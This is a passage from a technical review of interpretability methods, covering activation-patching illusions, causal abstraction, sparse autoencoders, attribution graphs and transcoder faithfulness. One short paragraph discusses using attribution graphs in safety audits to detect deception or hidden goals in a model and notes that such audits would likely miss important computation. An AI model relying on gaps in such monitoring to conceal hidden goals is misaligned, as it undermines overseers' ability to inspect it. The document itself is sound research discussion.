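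They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Such a patch can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that, in many layers, these patches are nearly equivalent to a well-known method of editing facts by slightly changing an MLP's weights. This would explain an earlier finding that the edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact where the edit was made.

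### The reply, and what is still disputed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the method for finding directions, which several of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. (This is not the team that studied group multiplication.)

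Their main argument is that the test for an illusion would also reject good directions. In the three-unit network, unit 3 is the obvious right answer, but its direction also has a disconnected part, because raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

The result of 1.8 depends on using the shortened direction without rescaling it. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but this result contradicts that. It doesn't much help Makelov and colleagues either, because the misleading direction shrinks to a multiple of the same vector and so also gives 5 after rescaling.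 The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from misleading ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions.

Wu and colleagues' general point is stronger. Activations vary with the input in many ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have some disconnected part. The evidence against the MLP direction is how much of its effect disappears when that part is removed.

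Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. The MLP patch changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A 50% fall in the logit difference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three components, each with an effect of this size, would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that the experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the other prompt's answer, and it would probably fail on new facts.

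When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patches in the residual stream changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for patches in the MLP. So although the two groups use different language, both place the information about name position in the residual stream after layer 8.

They still disagree about what the MLP direction means. The MLP might play no part in the task, or it might carry two signals about name position that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out cancellation, but they think it unlikely because, by their argument, almost any MLP between two communicating components should contain a direction like this. That seems a good reason to expect anyone who writes that such an MLP "represents name position" to give evidence that the model uses the direction when nobody is patching it.

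### Matching a network to an algorithm

Role labels are often part of a larger claim that the model follows a certain algorithm. Causal abstraction formally defines when such a claim is true. It matches each intermediate value in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations and requires that changing the value and changing the matching activations have the same effect.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose result the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches:

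| Run | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | Match | No match | No |
| D, E, F, F | No match | Match | No |
| First run, with "left pair" taken from the second | No match | No match | Yes |

If certain activations hold the value for the left pair, copying them from the second run into the first should change the network's answer to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such predictions that are correct.

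The relevant activations are rarely a tidy set of neurons, so researchers train an alignment map. It converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the value. The researchers swap those coordinates and convert the result back. The map is usually a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm matches any network, given five assumptions:

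- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task, as the algorithm does.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though the second and third can fail in some settings. The theorem holds because an unlimited map can compute the algorithm itself. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can in effect look up the values the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can select an activation that makes the network give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

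Maps like this can also be learned in practice. In a small network trained on the matching task, linear maps were much less accurate at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggests that the pair values are no longer easy to find there. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. Their accuracy exceeded 80% even when the network had random weights.

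Sutter and colleagues then tested an algorithm for the IOI task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Only the two largest models had learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. An untrained model can't be following the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it. (The flexible maps didn't succeed at everything. One algorithm for the matching task stayed near 50%, which the authors attribute to maps that were still too small.)

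Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test more informative because a linear map can fail. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability. A map with eight non-linear layers was almost perfect throughout, even before training. Testing on new names also helps. The learned map's accuracy was low when the training and test sentences shared no names.

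Whether the linear restriction is justified depends on how models represent information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), an essay on the theory, offers some support for it. The essay surveys the evidence and reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues are more doubtful about linearity. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

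*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. In one experiment, a more flexible linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether its verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but they failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility. Even perfect agreement under matching interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each value, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes.

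### Labels on features

Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder feature based on the texts that activate it. In automated scoring, a language model describes what those texts have in common, and that model or another then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. A high score means that the description fits the feature's activity.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found that automated scores did not distinguish them from trained models. One likely reason is that text itself has patterns. A random network may turn "Tuesday" into a distinctive activation, and an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The label "Tuesday" would then predict the feature's activity well, although the network has learned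 nothing about days.

The implied control is to repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights and report how the results differ. The same control revealed the problem with flexible alignment maps. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the idea by comparing autoencoders with random baselines.

A defender of autoencoders can answer that the scores are at fault. The paper's change of title supports this, since the original was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Defenders can also cite interventions, such as Makelov's 2024 report that autoencoder features matched supervised ones for steering on the IOI task. This is better evidence than a label score, but it shows that the features are useful for control without showing what role they play.

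Leask, Bussmann and colleagues raised a different problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which compares autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes. They inserted features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so something was missing from the smaller dictionary. Others could replace similar features it already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many features broke into parts. An "Einstein" feature, for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

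An author who claims that a model has a single feature for Einstein should therefore check whether that feature still appears when the dictionary size changes. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. This is a reasonable defence of autoencoders, but it means giving up the claim that they have found *the* units in which the model computes.

### The attention-head stress test

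Quirke's study, from June 2026, asks whether heads that pass the usual tests also carry a computation that can be moved to another prompt. It covers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. There were four tests:

- **Necessity.** Quirke set heads' outputs to zero and looked for sets of five that damaged one kind of question more than the others. With factual questions added as a comparison, there were 18 combinations of model and question type, and 13 had a clearly selective set.
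- **Decodability.** A simple classifier identified the kind of question from the selected heads' outputs with 76–93% accuracy.
- **Reversal.** After ablating a head, Quirke restored its normal output on the same prompt, either in the question or in the answer.
- **Transfer.** Quirke copied a head's output from one prompt into another that asked for a different operation.

In Qwen, ablating the five selected heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely for questions about clock times, and at most 1.6 times less likely for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's output in the question repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head.

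If this head carries the operation, patching in its output from an addition question should push the model to add when it has been asked to subtract. For example, the answer to "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" is 3:00, but patching in the head's output from "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" should push the model towards 7:00. In the experiment, a patch from an addition question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338. Other wrong answers became more likely too. The patch had transferred something general about the prompt, which could have been mistaken for addition without the control.

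Other heads had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way:

| Model and question type | Head | Damage repaired in the question | Change in log-probability of the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |

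These heads could be necessary, decodable and reversible without carrying an operation, because each of those results has other possible explanations. A head may maintain context that the rest of the model needs for any question of that type. Restoring a head's output restores everything it carried, so the repair doesn't show which part mattered. The operation may also be spread over many heads. Wu and colleagues found this for name position in GPT-2 small, where no single head in layer 8 carried a usable signal and the two most important heads together scored below 20%.

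The models may still have a portable representation of an operation, even though the transfers failed. The target question states its own operation, so the patch has to override it. Quirke checked the method with a direction already known to carry a task in Qwen. Adding the direction raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny transformer trained for the purpose, an override raised success from 4% to 94%, but only one of three training runs produced a representation strong enough to test. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The study is good evidence that passing the first three tests doesn't imply passing the fourth, but it is weak evidence about what the heads do.

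### Evidence for a role label

"Name position" is a well-supported label for the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found. They showed that activations along it separate sentences by name position. Patching it between sentences that differed only in name position changed the model's answer 74.8% of the time, on names and sentence templates that they hadn't used in training. The effect persisted when they removed the direction's disconnected part.

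They also found that the S-inhibition heads produce the signal by writing to this direction, and that the name movers use it. The direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Because every update at the last token passes through the residual stream, no earlier component can bypass the patch.

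With this evidence, an author can write that a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 carries name position on IOI sentences, and that the name movers use it to choose a name. There is no such evidence for the clock-time head in Qwen. An author could write that the head contributes to answering clock-time questions and that restoring its output in the question repairs most of the damage from ablating it, but not that it selects addition or subtraction.

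## Explaining a replacement model in place of the original network

The features in an attribution graph belong to a replacement model, so an author who uses them to explain the original network also has to show that the two models work alike. Evidence about the name-position direction doesn't require this step, because the direction is part of GPT-2 small itself.

This problem is older than transcoders. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticised training a second model to explain a complicated one. She argues that if the second model matched the original everywhere, it would equal the original and nobody would need both. An explanatory model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%.

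Rudin's other objection is that a replacement model can match the original's predictions while using different variables. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its predictions, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race, and she would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

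### Replacing the network layer by layer

ProPublica's model had to match only the final predictions, whereas a cross-layer transcoder is trained to match the output of every MLP in the network. It would do badly in training if it reached the right answers through unrelated intermediate values. The replacement model also keeps the original network's attention heads.

Ameisen and colleagues hope that this requirement, together with varied training text, makes a different mechanism less likely, but they say they cannot guarantee it. Even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function that gives different results on other inputs.

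Writing to later layers also lets a cross-layer feature skip steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders (one per layer) gave a path of seven features, all about Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original network's mechanism if that network strengthens the Copenhagen signal layer by layer.

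### Circuit tracing, step by step

The method begins with training the cross-layer transcoder. At each layer $\ell$, it reads the original's residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes feature strengths $a^\ell$. It then predicts the output of that layer's MLP from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

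JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The training loss has the same two parts as an ordinary transcoder's, with the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real MLP output $y^\ell$ summed over layers. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model has 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, about 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

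Next, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and run the network. This unaided replacement model matched the 18-layer model's token only half the time. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later features, so the errors can compound.

To study a single prompt, researchers make three changes so that the replacement model matches the original. They freeze every head's attention weights and the layer normalisation divisors at their values from the original's run, and they add each layer's reconstruction error to its output as a constant. The resulting local replacement model is valid only for that prompt.

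With attention and normalisation frozen, the influence of one feature on the input of another is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source, $W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is what it writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},\,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ carries the signal from the source to the target through the residual stream and frozen attention heads, but not through other MLPs. The sum covers every layer at which the source writes before the target reads.

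The edges into a feature add up to its input. Suppose a "say DAG" feature receives 2.0 from a "Digital" feature, 1.5 from an "Analytics" feature and 0.5 from an error node, which represents one of the added errors. Its input is 4.0, so it activates if its threshold is below 4.0.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes.

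People then label the features and group them into "supernodes". In the "DAG" graph, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts form one supernode because only the initial D matters on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. Labelling is also error-prone. From example texts, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They corrected the label by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but a complete check isn't possible for most concepts.

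### Why the outputs match exactly

On its own prompt $p$, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the reason, which is that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. For each MLP,

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}(p) + \big[\,y^{\ell}(p) - \hat{y}^{\ell}(p)\,\big] = y^{\ell}(p)$$

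This holds for any $\hat{y}^\ell$, so the exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is good or that the two models share a mechanism.

Consider an MLP that doubles a single number. On the prompt, its input is 3 and its output is 6. The table compares three substitutes, each with its error added as a constant:

| Substitute | Prediction for 3 | Added error | Total for 3 | Total if the input changes to 1 |
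|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the input | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Adds 2 to the input | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Always gives 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three replacements match the MLP on the prompt, including the one that ignores its input. They differ once the input changes, because their error terms stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it further away.

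### How much influence comes from error nodes

Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends without an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how little a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit for each node whose inputs come mostly from features or tokens.

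Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error node, and that feature gets 80% of its input from tokens and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The completeness score is 0.74, the average of the shares that don't come from error nodes (70% for the output and 80% for the feature), with the output weighted by 1 and the feature by 0.7.

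In one example, the model completes a patent-office phrase with "telephone". The graph for this prompt had a replacement score of 0.61, meaning that 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes, and a completeness score of 0.80. A graph built from ordinary transcoders scored 0.37 for replacement and 0.78 for completeness on the same prompt.

These scores describe the local replacement model, so a high score does not show that the original network uses the same paths. They also use the absolute size of each edge. For example, if a node receives 6 and −5 from two features and 1 from an error node, the error counts as one-twelfth of the input, although it supplies half of the net total of 2.

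Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of the computation that a graph is meant to show. One prompt, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features.

### Testing a graph in the original network

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by intervening in the original network. They change the strength of a group of features, insert the resulting MLP outputs, and record how later features and the final output change.

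One such test was on the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with 95. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, whereas by the same reasoning 6 + 6 would give 92. The interventions support the separation between last digit and size more strongly than they support any exact account of how the digits combine.

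Some agreement between the graph and an intervention is almost guaranteed. Suppose the graph has feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Suppressing A will almost always suppress B, because the intervention uses the same fixed weights and frozen attention that produced the edge from A to B. The effects on C and on the word are the informative results, because they depend on how the original network responds. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, treats the effect on the model's output as the most important evidence.

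In one of two broader comparisons, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and compared the change in each later feature with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. This is good evidence that the graphs pick out strong interactions, though some of the agreement is probably the guaranteed kind, and the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

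They then perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. The changes diverged considerably over further layers, especially in size. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but did slightly worse on this test, so more accurate reconstruction didn't make the mechanisms match more closely.

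The tests of individual graphs are easier to pass. The researchers usually change a whole supernode, and they choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Setting features to zero often doesn't change the answer, so they set them to a negative multiple of their original strength. In the "DAG" example, reversing the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the output, and the researchers had to set it to −5 times its original strength to get a clear one. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. But such a large change can also take the network outside its normal range, so the size of the response doesn't measure how much the feature normally contributes.

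### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

An attribution graph includes the information that attention heads carried from earlier tokens, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to those tokens. For some prompts, that is most of what a reader wants to understand.

One prompt introduces "Aunt Sally" and later ends with another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Induction heads find the token that followed the previous "Aunt" and copy it. The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the output but does not show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

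Multiple-choice questions are a more serious case. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer to the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the attention heads attended. The researchers had to investigate further by hand to find three features that activate on correct options and matter in interventions.

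The interventions have the same limitation because they also hold the attention patterns fixed. If suppressing a feature would normally make a head attend elsewhere, the experiment prevents that change.

### The Dallas example

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It might also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate.

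In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features and to the output. Direct positive edges also run from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph therefore shows that, on this prompt, the local replacement model uses both Texas as an intermediate step and a shortcut that skips it.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing them in the original network, so they couldn't regroup features to suit the results. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

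They also tried swapping one state for another. They identified features for California from a prompt about Oakland, then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than inhibition alone, because it tests for a specific new answer and not just for disruption of the original one. It shows that the original model can use a representation of the state to choose a capital, and that changing this representation changes the answer. Some swaps with places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that those features fit the mechanism less well.

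Neither the graph nor the interventions show how much of the normal answer depends on Texas and how much on the shortcut. The inhibition was too strong to measure this, and the swap introduced a signal that would be absent in an ordinary run. The experiments also do not show whether the model uses the same steps for other cities, or why its attention heads moved the relevant information to the end of the prompt. An author can write that the original model's answer on this prompt responds to its representation of the state, but claiming that the model answers such questions by first identifying the state would require tests on many of them.

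The labels also need care. One of the "Texas" features responds to texts about law and government in Texas, which have little to do with this question. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports machine-written labels for the same question, asked without the opening "Fact:". One feature is labeled "capital (economics)" because it activates on the word "capital" in texts about loans and markets. The label fits those texts, but it doesn't show that the model was thinking about finance when it answered "Austin".

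### The authors' success rate

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what was satisfying. It isn't an accuracy rate, since a graph can be readable and still be wrong.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents examples where its method succeeded, and describes them as existence proofs that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. Even in these cases, the examples cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Its study of rhyme planning found features for the planned word in about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

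This matters most for safety audits. Lindsey and colleagues think the method could sometimes reveal deception or a hidden goal but would very likely miss important computation. If a search found nothing, they would be only modestly less suspicious that the model is dangerous.

### Replications and revisions

Other researchers have since built similar replacement models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta. These results strengthen the claim that the method works outside Anthropic, but they can't show that the graphs match the original networks, because both scores describe the replacement model.

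*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 50% for the 18-layer model, because that test left out easy tokens. The paper uses the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason it found no circuit of a certain kind in the small model. That inference is too strong, because a replacement model can match the original's outputs and still miss one of its circuits.

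The Dallas result has better support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated the study on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct using the model's own MLP neurons instead of trained replacements. It found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. The method uses linear approximations to choose the neurons but evaluates the circuits on the original model. These findings make it much less likely that the intermediate step is an artefact of cross-layer transcoders, but they can't confirm the details of Claude's graph because they come from a different model.

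Labels have been less successful. *ADAG* (2026), which labels groups of units automatically, intervenes on one group at a time and lists the resulting outputs for the Dallas question. Intervening on the group labelled "state capital names" left the probability of "Austin" at 100%, while intervening on a group labelled for Sacramento and other capitals beginning with S lowered it to 1%. Backup components could explain the first result, but a reader could not have predicted either result from the labels.

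The most direct challenge to transcoders comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026). They built replacement models from the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a small linear correction. These models reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, yet their predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting behaviour.

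Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of several models, these "neuron features" account for more than half of all feature activity. To see whether features capture the MLP's computation, they compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to very small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05.

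The other features were also less stable. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. In dictionaries of a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both.

Other features can still be meaningful. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings were active, and transcoder features combined neurons into a cleaner signal for the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. They also tested only very small changes to the input, not full interventions.

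Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary and comes from two small open ones. The more a feature relied on its connections to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, which they take as a sign that these connections are unfaithful to the original model. If that holds more widely, it casts more doubt on the Dallas graph's shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" than on its step through Texas. Interventions and Llama's own neurons support the step through Texas. The shortcut rests on direct edges, and Lindsey and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders make long-range edges much more prominent. Until someone tests the shortcut separately, an author should attribute it to the replacement model.

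## How a replacement model can match the outputs by another mechanism

The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" may come from the transcoder rather than from Claude. A transcoder is trained to predict the MLP outputs accurately with few active features, not to follow the original network's steps. If another method uses fewer active features, the transcoder may learn that method instead.

In a preliminary note contrasting autoencoders with transcoders, Olah uses a toy model to show that a replacement model can use a different mechanism from the original model even when every feature is readable and the prediction error is small.

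### A transcoder that memorises one input

The original network in Olah's toy replaces each number in its input with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an input of −0.4, one neuron gives 0 and the other gives 0.4. In the ordinary training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the original neurons almost exactly.

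Olah then added a repeated input to the data, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When this input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a "datapoint feature", which activates on the input and produces its output in a single step. The features for the first three places also changed and no longer activate on the repeated input.

The transcoder memorised the repeated input with a single datapoint feature because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The original network did not memorise this input and processes it like any other, so the datapoint feature misrepresents the network's mechanism. Whether datapoint features formed depended on the frequency of the repeated input multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

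An invented case with three numbers shows what goes wrong. Let $p = (1, 1, 1)$, and suppose a substitute handles inputs near $p$ with a single feature:

$$\hat{y} = p \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

| Input | Original output | Substitute's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The original model and the replacement model give exactly the same outputs on the repeated input. When $x_1$ falls by 0.1, only one output changes in the original, but all three change in the replacement because they depend on the same sum.

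The Jacobian captures this difference. It is a matrix of slopes, with a row for each output and a column for each input, and it shows how much each output changes when an input changes slightly. At (1, 1, 1), the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{substitute}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

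### Matching the slopes

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the transcoder's training for the squared difference between the two matrices:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

In the three-number case the penalty is 6, because six entries differ by 1. A real layer has far too many entries for this. For one MLP in GPT-2 small, with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the Jacobian has about 590,000 entries for every token. Olah therefore estimates the penalty by multiplying both matrices by a random vector $v$ and comparing the results:

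$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \rVert_2^2$$

The constant $K$ depends on how $v$ is chosen. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, $K$ is 1. In the three-number case, the squared difference is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, the same as the full penalty.

In the toy problem, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the first three places stayed slightly off. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says that Jacobian matching "forces" a transcoder to learn a more similar procedure. Olah claims only that it works in at least some toy problems. A Jacobian still describes how outputs depend on inputs, so matching it is like also checking the outputs at neighbouring inputs. Olah argues for the method on the grounds that,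 in a single ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum of one term for each active neuron, built from that neuron's input and output weights. It therefore reflects the weights but stays the same under irrelevant changes, such as reordering the neurons.

A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without becoming more faithful. The usual sparsity penalty adds up the strengths of the features, so a barely active feature adds almost nothing to it, however steep the feature's slope. Suppose the invented substitute gains three features with strengths $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.99)$, $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.99)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_3 - 0.99)$, and each subtracts its strength from the outputs for the other two numbers. At (1, 1, 1), each has a strength of only 0.01 and the output is (0.98, 0.98, 0.98), but the Jacobian matches the original's. When $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the output is (0.88, 0.89, 0.89), slightly further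 from the correct (0.9, 1, 1) than it would be without the three features. Olah saw this kind of behavior in transcoders, and a sparsity penalty closer to a simple count of active features helped significantly.

He also doubts that a perfect match would be desirable. Suppose one feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When only that feature is active, he would expect the Jacobian to contain one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones that come from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that reproduced the weak responses would be copying interference.

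This makes the score of about 0.3 for the Gemma 3 4B transcoder hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated it as the cosine similarity between the entries of the two Jacobians, and by that measure the single-feature substitute above would score 0.58. A faithful transcoder would probably score below 1, but nobody knows how far below. Their comparison with neurons is more informative. In the late layers, the MLP's own most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did.

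Olah also thinks that having to match the network layer by layer limits how far a transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the network's. If two sorting programs had to hold the same list in memory after every step, they would probably be the same program. The datapoint feature shows that a transcoder can still diverge somewhat within a single layer.

### Skipping steps across layers

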